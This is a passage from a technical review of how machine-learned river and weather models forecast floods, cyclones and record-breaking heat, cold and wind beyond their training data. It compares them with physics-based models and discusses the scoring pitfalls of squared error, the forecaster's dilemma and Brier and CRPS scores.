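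Frame and colleagues also measured the error in each year's peak flow. The error grew with the return period for all the models, and faster for the Sacramento model than for the learned ones. Among the withheld floods, the LSTM had the lowest average error except for return periods of 25 to 50 and 50 to 100 years, where the National Water Model was slightly better. Those two groups had only 185 and 91 yearly peaks, compared with 1,260 for floods between 5 and 25 years, so the ranking for the rarest floods is based on little data.

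The design withholds floods that are large for their own catchment. Because the LSTM was trained on all the catchments together, many of these floods were probably beyond the local record but within the range of the combined data. The Sacramento model did not have this advantage, because it was fitted to each river's data alone. The comparison is reasonable, since Kratzert and colleagues recommend training LSTMs on pooled data, but it would be risky to extend the result to an LSTM trained on a single river.

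### Why conserving water did not help

The mass-conserving LSTM replaces the standard LSTM's memory cells with stores of water, measured in millimetres. Each day it divides the new rain among the cells in shares that add up to 1, moves water between cells without creating or destroying any, and lets each cell release a fraction of its contents. If a cell holds 30 mm and releases 40%, then 12 mm flows out and 18 mm stays. The forecast is the sum of these releases, excluding those from one "trash" cell, which takes up water that never reaches the gauge, such as water that evaporates. The network does not limit the stores with a tanh, so it does not have the standard LSTM's fixed ceiling.

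The standard LSTM and the mass-conserving network were about equally accurate in ordinary years, but the mass-conserving one did worse in the withheld flood years. This surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected the constraint to help in an unprecedented storm because a standard LSTM can drop excess water from its memory, while the constrained network must store or release it. They point out that a neural network can represent a very wide range of functions. A constraint can only remove some of them, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find during training.

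Errors in the rainfall data may also contribute to the traditional models' errors, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. If rain gauges miss part of a storm, a model that conserves water can't produce the whole flood, while a standard LSTM can learn to compensate for gauges that usually read low. But the mass-conserving network was given the same rainfall data as the Sacramento model, also had to account for all the water, and still did much better. Frame and colleagues conclude that the equations in the traditional models cause more error than the data do.

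### Hybrids on the same test

A physical core might help more if it contains more than a water balance. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 531 US catchments with the type of LSTM–HBV hybrid that Baste and colleagues later used in Switzerland. They again split the years at the five-year flood, which gave 9,489 catchment-years for training and 3,429 for testing, and discarded another 5,136 as buffers between the two sets. They compared the hybrid with the median forecast of five LSTMs and with a single HBV model tuned to each catchment.

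Over the whole test years, the LSTMs had a median NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV 0.64. The gaps were smaller at the flood peaks. The LSTMs had slightly smaller errors for floods with return periods below 25 years. For larger floods, the LSTMs and the hybrid differed by less than copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights. Above 100 years, HBV alone also performed about as well, but the typical error was close to 60% of the observed peak, too large for any of the models to be much use.

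The ceiling on the LSTMs' predictions explains some of their failures. With the large floods removed from training, the ceiling was 83.9 mm per day, and the highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 78.9. In a group of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did clearly better than the LSTMs on floods above the 100-year level. Seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors in that group had floods above the ceiling. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues warn that their split between training and test data makes this problem worse than it would be in practice.

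The hybrid and HBV have no ceiling and produced higher peaks, but they also underestimated the most extreme floods. In HBV, all water passes through stores that release it gradually, with no fast route for rain that runs straight over the ground, so the floods it simulates after sudden downpours are too low and too slow. In the hybrid, the LSTM can in principle correct for this by changing HBV's parameters from day to day. But in intense storms, the parameter that controls how much rain moves on to the other stores reached the limit of its permitted range. Two of the largest floods were in Oregon, where the river carried more water than the recorded rain supplied. The gauges may have missed rain, or melting snow may have added water that HBV's snow routine did not reproduce. Either way, a model that conserves water could not have matched those floods.

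In the synthetic Swiss storms, the hybrid model's forecast kept rising with rain. Measured floods show that such a forecast can still be far too low, which the synthetic storms could not reveal.

### How much of a hybrid's skill comes from the physics

The hybrid's advantage beyond the record depends on its physical part controlling the forecast. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) tested how much control that part has, using 671 catchments in Great Britain. They used an LSTM to set the parameters of three conceptual models. One was a reasonable model called SHM, and another had a single bucket of water. They designed the third, called Nonsense, to be physically implausible, with rain entering the slow groundwater store first and reaching the soil last.

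| Conceptual model | Median NSE alone | Median NSE with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |

A plain LSTM scored 0.865. Adding an LSTM therefore compensated for the flaws of even the absurd model, and the hybrid with the best physics scored lower than the hybrid with a single bucket.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measured how much the LSTM had to do in each case by calculating the entropy of its internal values, roughly how widely they spread during prediction. If the conceptual model describes a catchment well, the LSTM should have less to do, and its entropy should be lower than that of a plain LSTM. But the plain LSTM had the lowest entropy of all in 91% of the catchments, so adding the conceptual model usually made the task harder and the LSTM had to compensate.

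In one catchment, for example, the LSTM inside the Nonsense hybrid kept the level of the groundwater store constant, which in effect took that store out of use. It also varied the soil store's capacity to match the water in it, so new water ran straight out. The rest of the model behaved much like a single store with a delay. The hybrid's forecasts were good, but someone reading its diagram would get the wrong idea of how it made them.

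The test years, 1998 to 2008, were ordinary, so the results bear only indirectly on extremes. But they weaken the usual argument for hybrids, since an LSTM may bypass the conceptual model's stores, which are supposed to keep the forecast sensible in a record storm. The remaining 9% of catchments are a reason not to dismiss hybrids altogether, since at least one conceptual model made the LSTM's task easier there.

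### Weather models without strong cyclones

The river experiments remove floods that are extreme for one catchment. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere on Earth from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and its usual ERA5 training data from 1979 to 2015.

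Because air pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, Sun and colleagues withheld strong cyclones from training by removing every time step in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), along with the two time steps before it. This took out about 25% of the data and roughly corresponds to removing cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five classes. For a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They also made two versions that excluded strong cyclones from only one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks from different starting weights on each of these four training sets and on the full one.

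They tested the 25 networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that they class as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. Cyclones are weaker in ERA5 than in reality, so these categories apply to storms as ERA5 represents them. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

| Data removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
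|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| 25% at random, keeping strong cyclones | About the same as with the full data |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong Western Pacific cyclones | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |
| Strong North Atlantic cyclones | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions of the model predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none fell below 980 hPa in five days. When Sun and colleagues started this version from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data,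 it forecast that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone paths and weaker cyclones. A forecaster who relied on these usual scores would not know that the model would forecast a Category 5 storm as a moderate one.

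This version's training data contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where cyclones get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses instead of from condensing water vapour. Wind rises steeply as pressure falls in tropical cyclones, but the two are much more loosely linked in extratropical ones. Each value was therefore within the range of the training data, but the combination was new, and the examples from higher latitudes did not help.

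Strong cyclones from another tropical ocean helped. The version trained without Western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms in that basin, and both versions that left out a single basin did much better than the one trained without strong cyclones anywhere. This is evidence for translocation, and *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* has since examined a real-world case, the rainfall that hit Dubai in 2024. The Atlantic test was mild, however, because most of the world's strong cyclones stayed in the training set. Atlantic storms made up only 9% of the data removed when strong cyclones were left out everywhere, or about 2% of the full training set, while Western Pacific storms made up about 51% of the removed data.

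Sun and colleagues also checked whether missing physics could explain the failure. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

*g* × ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

*Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the storm's centre, *V* the speed of the wind around it, *g* gravity and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure field, and the right side is the outward forces that balance it. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy this balance, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The version trained with them still predicted strong cyclones much better, so enforcing the balance might not fix the other version's failure to predict them.

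Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, a 2022 model, because each network took about a week to train on four GPUs. They expect their result to hold for newer models, which learn in a similar way, but they haven't tested this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that, in a test on 178 cyclones, two newer operational ensemble models had a larger relative advantage over IFS-ENS near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. However, their training data included strong cyclones, so the test doesn't show how well they would forecast such storms without having trained on them.

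### Adding extremes back through simulation

Adding real observations of strong events can help a model that fails because its training data lack them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data and forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models. But such a database cannot include storms stronger than any observed. Sun and colleagues point out that giving rare events more weight in the loss has the same limit, so they suggest adding storms simulated with physics-based models to the training data.

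Simulating rare events by brute force takes a lot of computing, because a once-in-10,000-years heatwave appears on average once in 10,000 simulated years. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced the computing needed by steering simulations towards a very hot week in early August over France or the US Midwest. They ran 400 copies of a summer in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecast how each copy would turn out, and the method duplicated the promising copies and stopped the unpromising ones. The method also adjusts how much each copy counts, so that if one run becomes four, each counts for a quarter as much. It can therefore still estimate how often such a heatwave would happen.

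To check the results, Lancelin and colleagues ran PlaSim 50,000 times without steering. The 400 steered runs gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, whereas 400 unsteered runs were reliable only up to about 50 years. For heatwaves with a return period of 10,000 years, the method was more than 100 times as efficient by most measures, although by one measure for France the gain never exceeded a factor of 25.

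Lancelin and colleagues trained the AI model on 100 years of PlaSim data. When they used it alone to simulate 50,000 summers, its return periods were wrong even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. Its short forecasts were still good enough to identify the runs likely to produce heatwaves. PlaSim, the physics-based model, simulated the heatwaves themselves, so the AI model's errors made the method less efficient but did not bias the result. The study does not address how well PlaSim represents the real world.

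Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and search for small changes in the weather that would have turned it into an extreme one. They used NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of atmospheric motion and adds a learned correction. Because the computer can calculate how the forecast responds to every number in the starting state, it can adjust all of them at once by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The search minimises

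(forecast − target)² + penalty for changing the starting weather + penalty for abrupt changes in the first hour

The forecast is for the height of a low-lying pressure surface at one point off the US East Coast. This height drops as a storm there deepens. The penalties keep the starting weather close to the actual weather.

Hakim and Agrawal applied this method to Hurricane Fiona, which went north to Canada in 2022. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm turned west two days later, much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough in the jet stream, and little from changes to the hurricane itself. Four other hurricanes gave similar results, between 922 and 936 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal also perturbed Fiona's starting weather at random 1,000 times, and none of those forecasts came close to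 the adjusted storm. This suggests the storm is unlikely, but the method cannot give its probability. Temperatures in the trough were also near the coldest that weather balloons have recorded in the region at that time of year.

The same approach works for heat. Hakim and Agrawal cite a study by Whittaker and Di Luca (2026) that produced a version of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave 3.7 °C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ensemble forecasts.

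Lancelin and colleagues and Hakim and Agrawal all suggest using such events as training data, but neither team has tried it. The quality of the simulated storms could be an obstacle. The version of NeuralGCM that Hakim and Agrawal used divides the world into cells 2.8 degrees wide, about 300 km at the equator, which is too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane. Starting from the real weather, it forecast a pressure of 976 hPa for Fiona when the actual pressure was around 930 to 935 hPa. Somewhat reassuringly, finer versions of the model produced nearly the same Sandy-like storm from the altered weather, at 927 and 929 hPa. But all versions learned their correction from ERA5, so it may also be unreliable in a storm stronger than any in that record. A weather model trained on the simulated storms could also learn their errors. Researchers could check this by adding the storms to a training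 set without strong cyclones and testing the resulting model on real ones.

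## Scoring single forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Researchers can also test a model on unprecedented events without retraining it, by scoring its forecasts of weather records set after its training data end. In the first global test of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based HRES beat three leading AI weather models on new records of heat, cold and wind, although the AI models were mostly better on ordinary days. Other researchers have since questioned how much of that gap comes from a failure to extrapolate. Choosing test cases by their outcome penalizes any forecast that estimates the average of the possible outcomes.

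### How the test works

For each land cell and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, on a quarter-degree grid (about 28 km at the equator). Any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. They kept the limits fixed even after a new record, because a trained model does not learn from it. They excluded Antarctica because some AI models behave oddly there, and rain because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases.

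Sampling the weather at midnight and noon UTC gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. Even the heat records are only about one in 1,100 of the year's values, so they barely affect an average score. The number of independent events is far smaller than the number of records, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

Zhang and colleagues scored forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, up to ten days ahead, against ERA5, and scored HRES against its starting state, HRES-fc0. This is common practice because the two datasets differ and each model does best against the kind of data it starts from. The version of GraphCast used for the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 records may fall within the range of its training data.

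### Errors that grow with the margin

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE). Over all days in 2020, the AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). All except Pangu-Weather also beat it on temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

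The result was the same in 2018, for which no FuXi forecasts were available, and across seasons and climate zones. It also held when Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month, and when they defined temperature records by a moving 31-day window instead of by calendar month.

The AI models mostly forecast hot records too cool, cold records too warm and windy records too calm, and their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the event beat the old record. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and a mild tendency to forecast heat and wind records too low.

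The AI models also forecast too few records, so they missed many of those that occurred. HRES forecast about as many records as HRES-fc0 contained, though slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

To test whether AI models err on the same events, Zhang and colleagues scored each forecast 1 if it exceeded the record and 0 if not, then correlated the scores across models. All the AI models correlated positively with one another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, since two models that each follow the real weather will correlate even if their errors are unrelated. Shared misses are still likely, because models trained on squared error all approximate the same average of the possible outcomes, so they should all miss the records that this average misses.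 If three AI models agree that a record will stand, a forecaster should not treat them as three independent pieces of evidence.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the growing error as a sign that the AI models' forecasts have an implicit, "soft" cap near the most extreme value in the local training data. They argue that physics-based models have no such cap. They call it a structural extrapolation problem and expect AI ensembles to share it. In a press release from Zhang's university, KIT (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

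### Why a perfect average would also fall short

Squared error favours cautious forecasts. If a model forecasts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once for missing the storm where it happened and again for predicting one where it did not. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A smooth forecast with a weak storm spread over both places can score better.

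Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, analyse this with a simple model. The outcome is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecast has standard deviation *s* and correlation *ρ* with the outcome. The expected squared error is then

1 + *s*² − 2*ρs*

which is smallest when *s* = *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.8, the best forecast varies only 80% as much as the weather does. HRES, as a single physical run, has no such incentive to shrink its forecasts. The table compares the two kinds of forecast when both have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, and so contain the same information.

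| Forecast | RMSE, all days | Average shortfall when the outcome is 3 standard deviations above normal | RMSE on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed (*s* = 0.8) | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Full strength (*s* = 1) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The smoothed forecast scores better overall but worse on extremes. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, and here it occurs without any failure to extrapolate.

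Choosing the cases by outcome creates a related problem, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates with a simulation. A perfect forecaster knows everything about the outcome that can be known in advance. An "extremist" has the same knowledge but always adds 2.5 (two and a half standard deviations of the outcome). Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist, but over the highest 5% of outcomes it is 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. Scoring forecasts only on disasters therefore rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. The dilemma is that forecasters who stop doing so will look worse when the next disaster happens.

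For example, suppose that the true range of possible temperatures for tomorrow is a normal distribution with mean 39 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The ideal single forecast under squared error is 39 °C. On days with the same outlook that turn out hotter than some threshold *t*, this forecast is too low by an average of

2 × *φ*(*a*) / (1 − *Φ*(*a*)), with *a* = (*t* − 39)/2

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at *a* and *Φ* the area under it to the left of *a*. On the 31% of days above 40 °C, the ideal forecast is on average 2.3 °C too low. On the 7% above 42 °C, it is 3.9 °C too low, and on the 0.6% above 44 °C, it is 5.6 °C too low. The shortfall rises by about 0.8 °C for every degree added to the threshold, which is almost a straight line. Lerch and colleagues show that in their simulation the perfect forecast's average shortfall is exactly proportional to the outcome.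 Errors that grow linearly with the margin are therefore what an ideal average would produce, and they are not by themselves evidence of a cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same argument about this benchmark.

This does not yet explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same distribution, it would also average 39 °C on the days above 40 °C, the same low bias as the ideal forecast. Its RMSE would be 3.2 °C, against 2.5 °C for the ideal forecast. The choice of cases can favour HRES only if its single run follows the real weather more closely than a random draw would, or if it forecasts extremes too often.

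In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two physics-based forecasts of heat records in 2022, ECMWF's HRES and the average of ECMWF's ensemble. HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower RMSE. Averaging can therefore produce a shortfall on records even without a learned model. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of averaging, because the ensemble was also too cool on many records for other reasons.

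### How far the defences go

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the dilemma, citing Lerch and colleagues. They point out that the models' errors over all days are on a similar scale, so HRES cannot simply be forecasting extremes all the time. That similarity rules out a forecast that adds a large amount every day, but not the milder difference in the table above, where the overall errors are 0.60 and 0.63.

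Zhang and colleagues' best defence of their comparison is to choose cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Lerch and colleagues show that this is sound because an ideal forecast is unbiased given its own value. For example, on days when an ideal forecast is 39 °C, the observed temperature will average 39 °C. Zhang and colleagues took the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had the smaller error. Both models start from ECMWF's analysis of the current weather, and their forecasts depend only on that starting state. An ideal average given that state would have the lowest squared error on any set of cases chosen using only that state. HRES's smaller error therefore suggests that GraphCast was not the ideal average in these cases, which smoothing alone cannot explain.

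But the evidence is narrow because there were far fewer such cases than records, they exclude the records that GraphCast failed to forecast, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one AI model. GraphCast also starts from a coarser copy of the analysis than HRES does. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the benchmark on a coarser grid, the ranking on heat records that both models forecast depended on the reference data.

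Zhang and colleagues used precision-recall curves to test whether the AI models' only problem was forecasting records too rarely. Precision is the share of forecast records that happen, and recall is the share of actual records that the model forecast. They shifted all the forecasts up or down by a multiple of their standard deviation, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recalculated both measures for each shift. The right shift should correct a model that is uniformly too cautious. HRES still had higher precision than each AI model at the same recall.

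This reply is fair but incomplete. The size of the shift depends on how much a model's forecasts vary within a month, not on how uncertain each forecast is. As the weather becomes less predictable, smoothed forecasts vary less while their uncertainty grows, so the shift is smallest where it should be largest. The curves also use records in HRES-fc0 for HRES and records in ERA5 for the AI models, so they don't compare the models on the same events.

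To address that mismatch, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0 on the same records. HRES-fc0 contains 170,136 records for heat, 109,155 for cold and 338,235 for wind, more than ERA5, possibly because of its finer resolution. HRES again scored best. This resolves the objection about reference data but not the one about the forecaster's dilemma, since the cases are still selected by outcome and the AI models are still trained to predict the average.

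The operational test also weakens the view that forecasts of records fall short because the models must extrapolate. Operational GraphCast was further trained on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, so its training data contained the records it later forecast too weakly. Novelty therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, and smoothing is an obvious candidate for the rest.

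Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap in forecasts a day or two ahead, which smoothing does not easily explain. Those forecasts are the most accurate, so smoothing should matter least there. In the simple model above, the extra shortfall of the smoothed forecast is *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) times the outcome. For an outcome 3 standard deviations above normal, this is 0.48 standard deviations when *ρ* is 0.8 but only 0.14 when *ρ* is 0.95. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that the dilemma fades when the outcome is highly predictable. Part of the gap may come from checking HRES against its own analysis, which matters most when forecasts are very accurate. Apart from that, the gap at short lead times is the best sign in this benchmark of a weakness in the AI models themselves.

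### The same kind of forecasts under other scores

Another way to compare a smoothed forecast with a full-strength one is to correct both before scoring them. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, using GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES forecasts for 2020. For each place and lead time, they matched the year's forecasts with what happened and estimated a distribution of outcomes for each forecast value, requiring only that a higher forecast give a higher distribution. If a smoothed forecast of 36 °C was usually followed by 38 °C, the correction accounts for that.

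They then scored the part of each distribution beyond a threshold on all days, so that both false alarms and misses counted. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. This suggests that their forecasts contain at least as much information about extremes as HRES forecasts do, even when the forecast values are too low. But the correction used the same year of data as the test, so the scores measure potential skill that a forecaster might not achieve on future records. Since the corrected distributions contain only outcomes from that year, the method can't show whether a model extrapolates.

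*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shares authors with both the benchmark and *Forecaster's Dilemma*. It compares operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, with HRES on the records of 2022. It scores all four against HRES-fc0, which slightly favours HRES. The table converts their error rates, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, into counts for every 100 records that occurred.

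| Model | Heat: correct / false alarms | Cold: correct / false alarms | Wind: correct / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

HRES predicted about 50% more heat records than occurred, which helps its score on any test that ignores false alarms. It predicted about the right number of cold and wind records. The AI models correctly predicted fewer records of every kind than HRES and raised fewer false alarms.

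The ranking of the models depends on how the score weights these two errors. With squared error on observed records only, as in the original benchmark, HRES was generally best. Biegert and colleagues also used a version of squared error that covers all days but counts only the part of the scale beyond the record. Under this score, the AI models were far ahead at longer lead times, with Aurora generally best. This score is not neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If a forecast is 1 °C below the record and the outcome is 1 °C above it, the penalty is 1. If the forecast is 1 °C above and the outcome 1 °C below, the penalty is 3. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of HRES's total penalty. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a deadly heatwave would want the opposite weighting.

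When Biegert and colleagues corrected the forecasts before scoring them, HRES was no longer consistently better or worse than the AI models. They also split the squared-error score for values beyond the record into how well the forecasts distinguish between situations and how far their values are off. The models distinguished between situations about equally well, except for Pangu-Weather, which was consistently the worst. Most of the difference in scores came from how far the values were off. This supports the view that HRES and the better AI models have similar information about records and differ mainly in how strongly their forecasts reflect it.

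Wind is a partial exception. A cautious model should be right more often when it does forecast a record, and Aurora was, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were not. False alarms made up 68% of GraphCast's wind-record forecasts and 76% of Pangu-Weather's, compared with 62% for HRES, and both models missed more than 90% of the records that occurred. They did worse than HRES on both counts, so a different trade-off between misses and false alarms can't explain the gap. This fits the re-run by Van Velthoven and colleagues, in which HRES kept its smaller error on observed wind records whichever reference data they used. Smoothing may still contribute, since strong winds often cover small areas that averaging blurs.

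The table also rules out a hard cap at the local record. Pangu-Weather's training data end in 2017, but it forecast 37 heat records for every 100 that occurred in 2022, and half of those forecasts were right. A soft cap is harder to rule out because a cap, smoothing or both could produce the same pattern of errors. Comparing AI ensembles with physics-based ones is more direct. In tests by Wessel and colleagues and by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the AI ensembles mostly did better on heat records.

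## Scoring ensemble forecasts of record-breaking events

An ensemble gives the probability of a record instead of an average of the possible outcomes, which avoids the main problem with scoring single forecasts. In two studies of 2022 forecasts, both published in October 2026, AI ensembles mostly beat IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on heat records. The size of the gain, and sometimes the winner, depends on which dataset represents the true weather.

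### Scores that count false alarms

The Brier score measures how good a probability forecast is for an event that either happens or doesn't:

BS = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a new record a 40% chance scores 0.36 if the record is broken and 0.16 if it is not.

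Suppose the true chance is 40%. A forecaster who gives 40% can expect an average score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. One who is certain that the record will fall can expect 0.60, and one who rules it out can expect 0.40. No other probability scores better on average than the true one, so statisticians call this score proper. Scoring only the days on which the record fell would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who is always certain that it will fall would get a perfect 0.

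The Brier score takes no account of how far a forecast goes beyond the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does, because it adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value at or below *z*, *y* is the observed value, and 1(*y* ≤ *z*) is 1 when *y* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. The score is in the units of the forecast, such as degrees, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

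The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) uses the same formula as the CRPS but integrates only above a chosen threshold, such as the local record. For example, if the record is 40 °C and a five-member ensemble forecasts 37, 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding any temperature between 40 and 41 °C is 0.4, and between 41 and 42 °C it is 0.2. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, the twCRPS is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00 °C. If it reaches only 38 °C, the twCRPS is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20 °C, because the two members above the record are penalized even though the record stands. That penalty is small on any one day, but there are hundreds of ordinary days for every record, so false alarms can make up much of the average score.

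Both studies average these scores over all days and fix the thresholds in advance from past data, which keeps the scores proper. They also use "fair" versions, which correct for the number of members. The fair Brier score subtracts *p*(1 − *p*)/(*M* − 1) for an ensemble of *M* members, so a 64-member ensemble gains no advantage over a 50-member one from size alone. Both studies report skill, the percentage by which a model's average score is lower than that of IFS-ENS.

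### Heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared IFS-ENS with the operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, two ensemble models from Google DeepMind. They scored temperature forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead for every land cell of a quarter-degree grid, using HRES-fc0 as the reference. They defined records as Zhang and colleagues did, from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, but with a separate limit for each hour of the day, so an unusually warm night could count as a record.

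The table shows the results for records. The first three rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last row gives the range over all lead times. The corrected IFS-ENS has had a standard statistical adjustment.

| | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 | IFS-ENS, corrected | IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill over IFS-ENS | 21% | 24% | 14% | – |
| twCRPS skill over IFS-ENS | About 20% | 22–24% | 11–12% | – |
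| Records forecast for every 100 that occurred | About 105 | 103 | 139 | 68 |
| Records above every member | 11–21% | 9–17% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The AI models' advantage did not shrink at the record. For the hottest 10% of values, the Brier skill was 16% for GenCast and 23% for WeatherNext 2, no better than at the record itself. Skill declined with lead time. For the hottest 1%, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days. Skill also varied by region. WeatherNext 2 had a skill of over 30% in Asia, while GenCast's skill for records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern middle latitudes.

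A good score does not guarantee that the probabilities are right, so Wessel and colleagues also tested tail calibration. They compared the total probability each ensemble gave to records with the number that occurred (third row of the table). For each record that occurred, they then checked where the observed temperature fell within the part of the forecast above the old record. If a forecast gets the severity of records right, a tenth of the observations should fall in the top tenth of that part, and likewise for every other fraction. Both AI models were within two percentage points of this ideal.

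The members of IFS-ENS were too similar to one another. At short lead times their spread was only 65–70% of what it should have been given the size of the forecast errors, and most of the surprises were on the warm side. As a result, over a third of the records were hotter than all 50 members. Even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, about 1 in 51 of all outcomes would be hotter than every member, and the share would be higher among records because they are the hottest outcomes. Scoring ensembles by the share of records they miss this way also favours those that forecast too many, because it ignores forecast records that didn't occur. The corrected IFS-ENS did best on this measure but forecast 39% too many records.

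In the July 2022 heatwave in north-west Europe, the ensembles differed mainly at short lead times. Four and a half days ahead, all of them gave similar predictions for London at noon UTC on 19 July. As the day approached, the IFS-ENS members clustered below the observed temperature, and 36 and 12 hours ahead all of them were too cool. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. For Brussels, the AI forecasts were too hot at first but not later, while IFS-ENS was too cool throughout.

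These results do not strictly test extrapolation, because the thresholds stop at 2017 and WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021. Some of the "records" it forecast were therefore within the range of its training data for that location. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still extrapolate poorly, but conclude that any such weakness does not currently make AI ensembles worse than the operational physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat.

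### Corrections that distort the tail

Weather services usually adjust an ensemble statistically before they issue a forecast. The corrected IFS-ENS in the table uses a common method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the members with a normal distribution:

mean = *a* + *b* × (ensemble mean) + a seasonal term

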